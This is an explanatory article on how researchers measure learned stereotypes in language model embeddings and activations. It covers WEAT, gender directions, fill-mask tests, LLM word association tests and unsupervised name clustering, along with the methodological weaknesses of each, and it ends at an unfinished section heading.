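# Concept associations in language model embeddings and activations as evidence of learned stereotypes

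## What are embeddings, activations and stereotypes?

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The model's representation of each word, name or passage is a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors of related concepts often lie close together. An association is a measured tendency of two concepts to lie close together or to become active together, whatever the cause.

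Researchers map these associations, often by clustering, in which an algorithm groups items whose vectors or activity patterns are similar. Some clusters resemble geographic groupings, while others resemble the stereotypes that people hold about one another. Some researchers take the latter as evidence that the model learned those stereotypes from its training text. Whether that interpretation is right depends partly on what the numbers represent, which differs between the older word vectors and the large models in use today.

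### How neighbouring words produce a vector

In the 1950s, several linguists proposed what is now called the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, served over rice and praised for its leaves, will guess that it is a green vegetable, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) represents each word as a vector of counts, one for every other word that might appear near it. Words with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings.

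A static embedding compresses that information into one fixed vector per word, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long and the same in every context. The best-known software for learning such vectors is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013. Its skip-gram method starts by giving every word random vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program then moves through a large body of text. At the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on each side, it records four real pairs, among them apricot–jam. For each real pair it also draws a few random words, such as "aardvark" or "Tolstoy", to make false pairs. The estimated probability that a pair is real is

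P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

where w is the target's vector, c is the other word's vector, and c·w is their dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. After each guess the program shifts the vectors slightly, so that the dot product rises for real pairs and falls for false ones. Nobody needs the guesses themselves. When training ends, the vectors are the product.

"Ongchoi" and "spinach" may never appear in the same sentence, but training pulls both their vectors towards those for "garlic" and "rice", so they end up pointing in much the same direction. Goldberg and Levy (2014) offered this intuition in *word2vec Explained* and called it "very hand-wavy". They also wrote "We don't really know" about why the method produces good vectors.

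The mathematics has since caught up. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier result that ties the learned vectors to a table M of co-occurrence statistics. Its entry for words i and j is approximately

M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the two words share a window, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall probabilities. The entry is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance. The embedding consists of the strongest patterns in this table, which are its top eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) points out that vectors with more entries keep finer patterns. Because each pattern is an eigenvector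 of M, a word's entry in it is a weighted sum of the entries in that word's row of M, divided by the eigenvalue. Two words with the same row therefore get the same vector.

Two words can be linked in text in more than one way. "Wrote" and "book" tend to appear near each other, which linguists call first-order co-occurrence. "Wrote" and "said" have similar neighbours, which is called second-order co-occurrence. The width of the window affects which relation dominates. Jurafsky and Martin report that the nearest words to "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools when the window covers two words on each side, but are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it covers five. Neither relation guarantees a shared meaning. "Hot" and "cold" fit many of the same sentences, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) warns that similar vectors show only that two words occur in similar contexts.

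### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two dimensions are enough to see it work. The counts below, which Jurafsky and Martin take from Wikipedia, give how often each word appears near "pie" and near "computer".

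| Word | near "pie" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

On a graph, the arrow for "cherry" lies almost flat along the pie axis, while the arrows for "digital" and "information" both point almost straight up the computer axis. For "digital" and "information", the formula gives (5×5 + 1,670×3,325) / (1,670 × 3,325), or very nearly 1. For "cherry" and "information", it gives (442×5 + 2×3,325) / (442 × 3,325), or about 0.006. The arrow for "information" is about twice as long as the one for "digital", mostly because the word is more common. The formula divides by the lengths to remove that difference, because a raw dot product would favour frequent words.

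Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but researchers usually plot them in two. This distorts some distances, so a tight cluster in a plot is a reason to check the cosine similarities between the original embeddings.

### From tokens to activations

A static embedding gives the word "bank" the same vector whether it means the edge of a pond or a lender. Most of today's large language models are transformers, neural networks that start with a fixed vector for each piece of text and then revise it based on the surrounding words.

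The model first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer has two main parts. Attention compares a token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds in a weighted mixture of information from those earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions:

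x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running total x is the residual stream. In the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", attention can bring information from "pond" to the position of "bank", so that the vector there comes to represent the water's edge. Most of these models work from left to right, so the vector at each word can only use information from that word and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin note that in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" may have aspects of both the chicken and the road, because the model has not yet processed "tired", which shows that "it" means the chicken.

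Activations are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer while it processes a particular input. A phrase like "the model's vector for Inverness" is therefore incomplete without the sentence, the layer and the token. The token must be specified because a name can span several. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) gave Pythia-2.8B the names of places and historical figures, 97% of which spanned more than one token, and took the activation at the last token of each name, where attention can combine information from the earlier tokens.

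A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network. In the basic design, it takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its input weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function to produce one number, its activation. The network multiplies the neuron's output weights by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. Two neurons co-activate if they are active on the same inputs more often than would happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons as often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active for several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A single neuron therefore takes part in representing many concepts.

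A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's representations. To look for geography, they might collect the activations at one layer for thousands of place names, fit a linear formula that predicts latitude from each vector, and test the formula on places that weren't used to fit it. If the predictions are accurate, latitude can be decoded from the representations at that layer. As Barenholtz stresses, this is not in itself evidence that the model uses the information. The probe is separate from the model, and the researchers chose which property it would predict.

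A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a feature, consists of a direction and a rule for how strongly it is present in a given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Training penalised both the error in the reconstructed activation and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty kept the average number of features active on any token below 300. The concepts are not specified in advance, so researchers label each feature after training, usually from the texts that activate it most. For example, they labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all its top examples mention the bridge.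 Such labels are interpretations, and this feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it.

### Stereotypes, cultural associations and facts

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, applied to individuals because they belong to it. For example, someone who believes that Scots are mean with money expects a particular Scot to tip badly before meeting them. Stereotypes can be flattering, like the belief that East Asian students are good at mathematics, and some are true on average, but they still involve judging a person by their group.

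A cultural association links a group or place to its customs, names, objects or settings, and need not involve any belief about individuals. For example, people can instantly connect Scotland with bagpipes without having an opinion about whether a particular Scottish person plays them.

A factual regularity is a link between concepts that reflects a pattern in the world. For example, Inverness is in the Scottish Highlands, so texts about one often mention the other.

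The same pair of words can be linked by a fact, a cultural emblem or a stereotype. Scotland has many whisky distilleries, whisky is a national emblem, and the assumption that a new Scottish colleague must be a drinker is a stereotype. Training does not separate these associations, because all of them help to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with two sentences in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. A model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" learns a fact about Virginia Woolf. A model that is repeatedly trained on "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with men.

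Whether a language model can hold beliefs is a philosophical question. Tests of word vectors avoid it by borrowing from psychology's indirect measures of association. For a model that produces text, a workable substitute for asking about beliefs is to test whether it treats an individual differently because of a sign of group membership, such as a name.

### An invented cluster and four claims about it

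Suppose an algorithm groups several thousand words by the similarity of their vectors, and one cluster contains "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather". This cluster is invented, but real ones are hard to interpret because they also mix different kinds of words, here a city, a woman's given name, a word for a valley and a moorland shrub. "Heather" is also a woman's name. Barenholtz looked up words in lower case in GloVe, a set of static vectors. In a lowercase vocabulary, the shrub and the name share a single vector.

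An observer might label this cluster "Scottish" and go on to say that the model has a stereotype of Scottish women. At least four claims could lie behind such a statement:

1. The words co-occur in text.
2. The model's representations carry the link.
3. The link affects the model's outputs.
4. A particular internal mechanism produces that effect.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and proving any of them would not show whether the link is a stereotype. A model that sets a story about someone named Fiona in a glen may be drawing on a cultural association. The case for calling the link a stereotype would be much stronger if the model rated her loan application lower because it associated her name with Scots and Scots with stinginess.

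Researchers can measure the co-occurrence of "Fiona" and "Inverness" by counting how often the two words share a window of text and comparing that count with what their separate frequencies predict. The count should come from the model's own training text or something close to it. Closeness in the vector space doesn't establish co-occurrence, because two words can get similar vectors from shared neighbours without ever appearing together.

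Evidence of a link in the representations can be cosines between vectors, a probe that predicts "Scottish" from the activations for "Fiona", or an SAE feature active on all four words. The result holds for the layer and inputs that the researchers tested, and it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the link. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a strongly active feature may have no effect, since a later layer can cancel it.

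To learn whether a name affects a model's outputs, researchers have to test the outputs themselves. They could give the model two versions of a story that differ only in the name, Fiona in one and Ingrid in the other, and compare where it sets the next scene. A difference would show that the name affects the setting, but not that the link found in the cluster is responsible, because the name could act by some other route. To test that, they would have to change the link itself, for instance by ablation, which removes a feature or direction from the activations, and see whether the difference between the two stories shrinks. For features, Templeton and colleagues likewise separate whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active from whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

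A mechanism is the series of internal steps by which a model gets from a given input to a given output. One hypothesis for the invented case is that feed-forward networks in early layers add something like "Scottish" at the last token of "Fiona", that attention in later layers carries it to the point where the model is about to name a place, and that this raises the probability of "Inverness". Every step could be wrong even if the ablation worked. Researchers can check the steps by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another at a chosen layer and token. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation at "Fiona" into the Ingrid story should make the model more likely to set the scene in the Highlands, and blocking the later attention step should prevent this.

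## How do association tests measure a stereotype in word vectors?

The best-known early evidence that representations carry social associations comes from static embeddings. Researchers chose one set of words to represent a group and another to represent a trait, then measured how close the vectors for the two sets were. The most widely used test of this kind, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is modeled on an experiment with human participants.

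### From reaction times to cosines

In 1998 the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures associations that people may not report or notice. A participant sorts words into categories with two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects share the other key with unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings swap. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness sorts faster in the first round, and the test uses the difference in speed to measure the association.

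Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. WEAT needs four lists. Two lists of target words, X and Y, stand for the things under comparison, such as flowers and insects. Two lists of attribute words, A and B, stand for the traits, such as pleasant and unpleasant. The association score of a single target word w is

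s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

A positive score means that the word lies closer to A. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and subtracts:

S = (sum of s over X) − (sum of s over Y)

To find out whether S could be an accident of which words ended up in which list, a permutation test pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. The effect size puts the gap between the lists on a common scale:

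d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

Suppose each target list holds two names. Those in X score 0.20 and 0.10, and those in Y score −0.10 and 0.00. The means are 0.15 and −0.05, so the gap is 0.20. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) specifies the sample standard deviation for this formula, which is about 0.129 for these four scores. Dividing the gap by it gives an effect size of about 1.55, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

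The p-value is much less impressive. Four names split into two labelled pairs in six ways, which give values of S of 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.40. Only the real split reaches 0.40, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. (The original formula counts only splits that beat the real one, which would make p zero here. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, count ties to avoid this.)

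With two names a side, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, whatever the scores. The minimum is 1/20 with three names a side, 1/70 with four and 1/12,870 with eight. A short list can therefore produce a very large effect size with almost no evidence that the pattern would hold for other names. The effect size also doesn't measure how strong the associations are, since d would still be 1.55 if all four scores were ten times smaller.

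### What the original tests found

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and repeated it on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. They took their word lists from published psychology studies. The table gives effect sizes for five of their ten tests, alongside those from the experiments on people.

| Target lists | Attribute lists | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
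|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | male / female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten tests gave significant results in the expected direction on GloVe, and all but the test of young and old people's names did on word2vec. Caliskan and colleagues attributed the weaker replication to word2vec's smaller training text, in which many names are rare and their co-occurrence counts are noisy.

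The effect sizes in the "People" column are not comparable with the others, because an IAT effect size depends on how much participants vary, while a WEAT effect size depends on how much words vary. An embedding also pools the work of all the writers of its training text, so we can't tell from it whether a few of them or nearly all share an association.

Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from a field experiment in which two economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the candidates' names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In GloVe vectors, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This fits the idea that employers had learned the same association found in the vectors, but it can't show that the association affected their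 decisions.

Much of the gender information in word vectors reflects real differences in how many women and men hold a job or have a name, which complicates calling it a stereotype. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues computed how much closer each word lay to female words than to male ones, and compared the result with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 names that both men and women use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. A correlation doesn't show that the associations are proportionate to the real imbalances, though, and text may exaggerate them.

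WEAT produces the same kind of number for flowers, nurses and African American names, so we can't tell from the cosines alone whether an association is a stereotype. Caliskan and colleagues call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, which we have to judge from knowledge of society.

### Gender as a direction

A year earlier, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, looked for gender as a direction in the vector space. They took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, since "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and names have other associations. But a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variation among them, and they called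 it the gender direction, g. The cosine between g and a word's vector measures how strongly the word is associated with one gender over the other.

To get one number for a whole embedding, they averaged the size of this lean over a list N of words that ought to be neutral:

Direct Bias = average of |cos(w, g)|^c over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how much small leanings count. With c = 1 and 327 occupation words, the result for the Google News vectors was 0.08.

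The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" was enough to put jobs in a recognisable order. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". Raw counts of word pairs would have been misleading, because "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers mention gender only when it is unexpected. The vector for "nurse" still lies closer to "female" than to "male", which Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute to second-order co-occurrence.

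Their study also includes a direct check against people's judgement of what is a stereotype, which WEAT lacks. Ten crowd workers in the United States rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. These ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the she–he axis. Workers also judged 150 analogies that an algorithm had generated by finding pairs of nearby words whose difference ran parallel to she–he. At least half the workers found a gender stereotype in 29 of them, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", while 72 were rated appropriate, such as "queen" and "king". The vectors therefore reflect some stereotypes that people recognise, but most of the analogies along the gender axis were not judged stereotypical.

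### Sentences, blanks and current models

Both methods require one vector per word. To test models that compute activations from a whole sentence, May and colleagues put each word into bland sentences, such as "This is Katie." and "That is happy.", and applied the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. They tried seven systems, including the early transformers BERT and GPT. They also added stereotypes that single words cannot easily express, such as the "angry black woman".

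The results were inconsistent. The tests of mathematics versus arts and science versus arts should give similar p-values because the contrasts are nearly the same, but the values differed sharply in BERT, GPT and one other system. BERT showed little sign of most of the biases. May and colleagues warned against taking this as evidence that BERT was unbiased, because such tests "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". They suspected that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models, or that the templates were less neutral than they looked.

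Bao, in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)* (2024), dropped the cosines and used the probabilities that BERT models produce. These models learn by predicting hidden words, so a researcher can hide a word in a sentence such as "The ___ works as a nurse" and compare the candidates:

log P(man) − log P(woman)

A sentence can specify how two concepts are related, while a cosine only measures how close their vectors are. Close vectors for "I" and "happy" are consistent with both "I am happy" and "I want to be happy". Bao also compares each result with that for another target, since a model may assign a higher probability to "like" than to "dislike" in almost any sentence. Averaged over twelve BERT models and four sentence templates, the scores for the same 50 occupations correlated at 0.74 with the percentage of men in each job, compared with 0.89 for static vectors on the same data. Individual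 models agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.28 for a single model and 0.82 for the average, so one model's score is weak evidence about language in general.

Studies of models from 2025 and 2026 often go a step further and use only the text that a model writes. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) gives access as a reason: researchers can't easily get at the embeddings of models with billions of parameters. (The obstacle is greatest for commercial models, whose developers keep the weights private.) A common choice is the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai and colleagues devised in 2024. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as terms for careers and for family life, and two names, such as Ben and Julia. The model has to write one of the names after each word. As *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social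 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the score is

(share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1. A model that assigns seven of eight career words to Ben and six of eight family words to Julia scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or about 0.63.

Researchers have applied the test to many groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. In most cases the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), the models had to assign adjectives such as "careless" to either a writer using dialect or a writer using standard German. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026)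 extends the method to GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 4. Some of its prompts name the language variety and others do not, because earlier work had found more biased answers when the prompt named it.

Despite its origins, this test measures a choice in the output, not a representation. The forced choice also doesn't show how strong the preference is. If a model always writes its most probable answer, a very slight preference for Ben on every career word produces the same score as an overwhelming one.

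### The choice of seed words

Each of these methods starts from seed words that researchers pick to stand for a concept, and the result can change with the words they pick. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that a different choice can reverse the result. WEAT scores "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size has its maximum magnitude of 2 in both cases.

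Single-word lists are an extreme case, but longer lists have problems too. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers. They measured how close several published lists of female words were to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for romance novels, but their results for history and biography varied so widely that a scholar comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions with different lists. The gender direction also depends on how the words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "she" might be paired with "son" instead of "he", no single direction dominated any more. For social class, the shuffled pairs explained more of the variation than the intended pairs.

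Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from earlier psychology experiments, so they could not tune them to get a result. But borrowed lists can still be flawed. The list of unpleasant words in the original IAT includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer". Names could lie close to these words because news reports mention them together, even if no writer finds the people unpleasant. When Caliskan and colleagues retested the résumé names with a shorter list that has no such words, only terms like "agony", "nasty" and "awful", the association remained, but the effect size fell from 1.50 to 1.28 on GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 on word2vec.

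Antoniak and Mimno recommend routinely making this kind of comparison, tracing where each word list came from, and publishing every list in full. Some researchers generate the tests with an algorithm instead of picking lists by hand.

The permutation test does not guard against badly chosen attribute words, because it reshuffles only the targets. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) object more broadly that WEAT averages the cosines before testing them, which hides how much they vary from word to word. They instead model each cosine and add two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary human attributes that belong to no stereotype. On published lists for religion, gender and race, the uncertainty was wide and the differences between stereotyped and control words were mostly small. They concluded that lists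 of the usual length seldom provide strong evidence of systematic bias.

### How cosine scores behave

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that in WEAT the cosine's division by vector length can create an association from nothing. Suppose a neutral word w has the same dot product, 6, with two attribute words x and y, and that the lengths of w, x and y are 3, 4 and 5. Then

cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = 6/(3×4) − 6/(3×5) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

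The word appears to favour x only because the vector for x is shorter. More frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so WEAT implicitly requires the two attribute lists to be equally frequent in the training text. "Man" and "woman" roughly meet this condition, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that WEAT makes an error whose direction depends on which attribute word is more common.

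One proposed measure replaces the cosine with the plain dot product of a word's vector and a gender direction. This measure is directly related to co-occurrence statistics, so it can also be used to compare the vectors with the text they were trained on. On average, skip-gram training made most words no more gendered than they were in the text, but it amplified the gender association of stereotyped words such as "nurse".

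Another difficulty is that the effect size can be zero even when individual words are clearly biased, as Schröder, Schulz and colleagues proved in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024). If the words in X score 0.2 and −0.2, and so do the words in Y, the means are equal and d is 0, although every word is biased. The effect size can also move in the wrong direction. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a selection of job titles that separated more cleanly into stereotypically male and female jobs had a lower effect size than a selection in which the two groups overlapped.

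Direct Bias has a similar weakness. In a BERT model, two unusual word pairs out of 25 largely determined the gender direction, which barely reflected the other 23. Researchers can catch this by checking how well the pairs agree before combining them.

Schröder and colleagues argue that researchers can use WEAT to confirm that a particular bias exists, but not to measure how large it is. This rules out the common practice of ranking models by their WEAT scores. Whether a score predicts what a system does is a separate question. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) points out that WEAT began as an indicator of bias and that researchers only later repurposed it as a predictor.

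### Several associations in one score

WEAT compares two comparisons, so quite different situations can produce the same number. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) splits the test into three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 tests each target list separately against the two attribute lists. Level 3 gives the four average cosines and their spread. The table shows the paper's results for some of the original tests on GloVe. A positive value at Level 2 means that the target list is closer to the first attribute list, and an asterisk marks a significant result.

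| Target lists | Attribute lists | Level 1 | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Science / arts | male / female | 1.23* | 0.83* | −0.05 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |

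Flower words lie closer to pleasant words and insect words closer to unpleasant ones, as one would expect from the score. None of the tests about social groups shows this two-way split. Old people's names lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but less so than young people's names. Female names are close to family words, but male names have no significant link to career words, so the results support only the second half of the usual summary, "men with career, women with family".

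African American names have an average cosine of −0.01 with pleasant words and 0.00 with unpleasant ones, while European American names have 0.12 and 0.09. The large WEAT score therefore reflects a slight lean towards pleasant words among European American names and almost no association with either list among African American names. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the African American names were too rare in the training text to acquire strong links with either list. This is a different problem from hostile descriptions and would need a different remedy.

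Level 3 also shows when cosines have stopped being informative. In the smallest GPT-2 model, nearly all the averages lie between 0.97 and 0.99 because the vectors all point in almost the same direction, and even flowers and insects do not differ significantly. In the largest GPT-2 model, the averages lie between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the usual result for flowers reappears, with an effect size of 1.65. The erratic results for sentences may have a similar cause.

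ML-EAT still depends on the chosen words, and a non-significant result at Level 2 may only mean that the word lists were too short. But the test can change how a trend is interpreted. Wolfe and colleagues applied it to embeddings trained on English books from each decade since the 1810s. The WEAT score linking mathematics with men and the arts with women fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, its highest level since the 1920s. At Level 2, the arts had a large and significant association with women in the 1920s, but in the 1990s neither subject had a significant association with either sex. The WEAT score alone would suggest that the old stereotype had returned.

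## What appears when names and words are clustered without a hypothesis?

Association tests like WEAT can find only the associations that researchers think to test. A researcher in the United States may write word lists for race and gender without thinking of caste, and so miss a bias against people with certain Indian surnames. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga et al., 2019) gives this example and proposes an algorithm that needs no list of social groups. The algorithm takes an embedding and a large set of names, clusters the names by their vectors alone, and reports which words are associated with each cluster.

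### From names to associations

Swinger and colleagues took the names from US Social Security records for 1938 to 2017, keeping every first name that appears at least 1,000 times. These names cover more than 99% of the people in the data. Other uses dominate the vectors of some names, such as "Virginia", which is mostly a state, and "May", which is a month and a verb. To remove these, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell names from randomly chosen frequent words, and dropped the 20% of names that scored as least name-like.

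They then grouped the remaining names with k-means, the most common clustering method. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The program starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters even if the data contain no natural groups. For the names, about 6,300 in the word2vec vectors, k was 12. A separate run sorted the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 categories. Many of these matched topics such as food, family, occupations and sport, although nobody had defined the categories in advance.

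The next step looks for words that set one group of names apart. Within each category, the algorithm assigns every word to the name group whose average vector is closest, so that no word can count for two groups. From each group's share it picks the three words with the highest score:

score(w) = (x − m)·(w − a)

where x is the average vector of the name group, m is the mean of the 12 group averages, w is the word's vector and a is the average vector of the category. Subtracting m removes what all names have in common, and subtracting a removes what all food words, say, have in common. "Kosher" scores highly for a group if its difference from other food words runs roughly parallel to the group's difference from other names.

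A category has about 470 words on average, so the best three would score fairly well even if names and words were unrelated. To measure how well, the researchers randomly rotated the name vectors relative to the word vectors 10,000 times and picked the best three words again after each rotation. A rotation preserves the distances among names and among words but destroys any alignment between the two groups. The p-value is the share of rotations that scored at least as high as the real vectors.

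Twelve groups and 64 categories make 768 possible associations. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 38 would pass by chance even if none were real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one, at rank r, that is no greater than 0.05 × r/768. All associations up to that rank count as significant, and on average no more than 5% of them should be false positives.

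The words must be picked again after each rotation, because the selection alone can produce a significant result. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, also used k-means to discover new kinds of association, with 3,000 clusters each for news, Twitter and biomedical vectors and 100 for a small Wikipedia-based set. They listed the words in each cluster that leaned furthest towards male and female terms, then ran WEAT on those lists with the same terms. Every cluster had a p-value below 0.001, and the effect sizes averaged between 1.67 and 1.89. But the lists already separated the most male words from the most female ones, so no reshuffling could give a higher score, and random vectors would have passed too.

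The lists are still informative. In one news cluster about food, "juicy steaks" was among the most male phrases and "decorate cupcakes" among the most female. Another cluster separated male basketball players from female ones. Chaloner and Maldonado acknowledge that their method mixes harmless gendered words, such as people's names, with more harmful associations.

### What the groups had in common

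Swinger and colleagues added demographic statistics only after the clustering, and the statistics differed widely between groups. In the word2vec vectors, the share of women ranged from 98% in two groups to 4% in another, and the average year of birth ranged from 1968 to 1993. One group was 70% Hispanic, and no other was more than 10%. Another group, of 125 names, was recognisably Israeli and included the names of several relatives of one of the researchers. In Microsoft's *What are the biases in my data?*, that researcher recalls being surprised by the group because so few people in the population are Jewish.

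The table shows six of the 12 groups and the words the algorithm picked for them from a category of food words and a category of buildings and places.

| Most central names | Female | Food | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% | cookbook, baking, baked goods | log cabin, library, fairgrounds |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Tyrique | 89% | sweet potatoes, macaroni, green beans | front porch, carport, duplex |
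| Kamal, Nailah, Kya | 65% | saffron, halal, sweets | locality, mosque, slum |
| Daniela, Lucien, Marko | 59% | mozzarella, foie gras, caviar | prefecture, chalet, sauna |
| Yael, Moses, Michal | 40% | kosher, hummus, bagel | synagogues, constructions, hilltop |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon | 5% | fried chicken, crawfish, grams | apartment complex, barbershop, nightclub |

Many of these may be only cultural associations or facts. People called Lucien or Marko often live in countries with prefectures and chalets. "Constructions" and "hilltop" probably come from news reports about Israeli settlements, since the political words for the same group were "disengagement", "intifada" and "settlers". Other results are much closer to a stereotype. For a group of mainly male names with the second-largest share of Black people, the words in the crime category were "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault"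 and "felonious assault".

Of the 768 possible associations, 235 were significant in the word2vec vectors, 160 in a set of fastText vectors and 442 in GloVe. A significant result in the rotation test means only that names and words line up better than they would by chance, and a shared news topic is enough to produce that.

The names at the centre of a group can also misrepresent the rest. The five names shown for the last group in the table are Dashaun, Jamell, Marlon, Davonta and Demetrius, and many Americans would label the group Black. According to the demographic statistics, the whole group is 32% Black and 59% White.

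### Asking people to match, not to confirm

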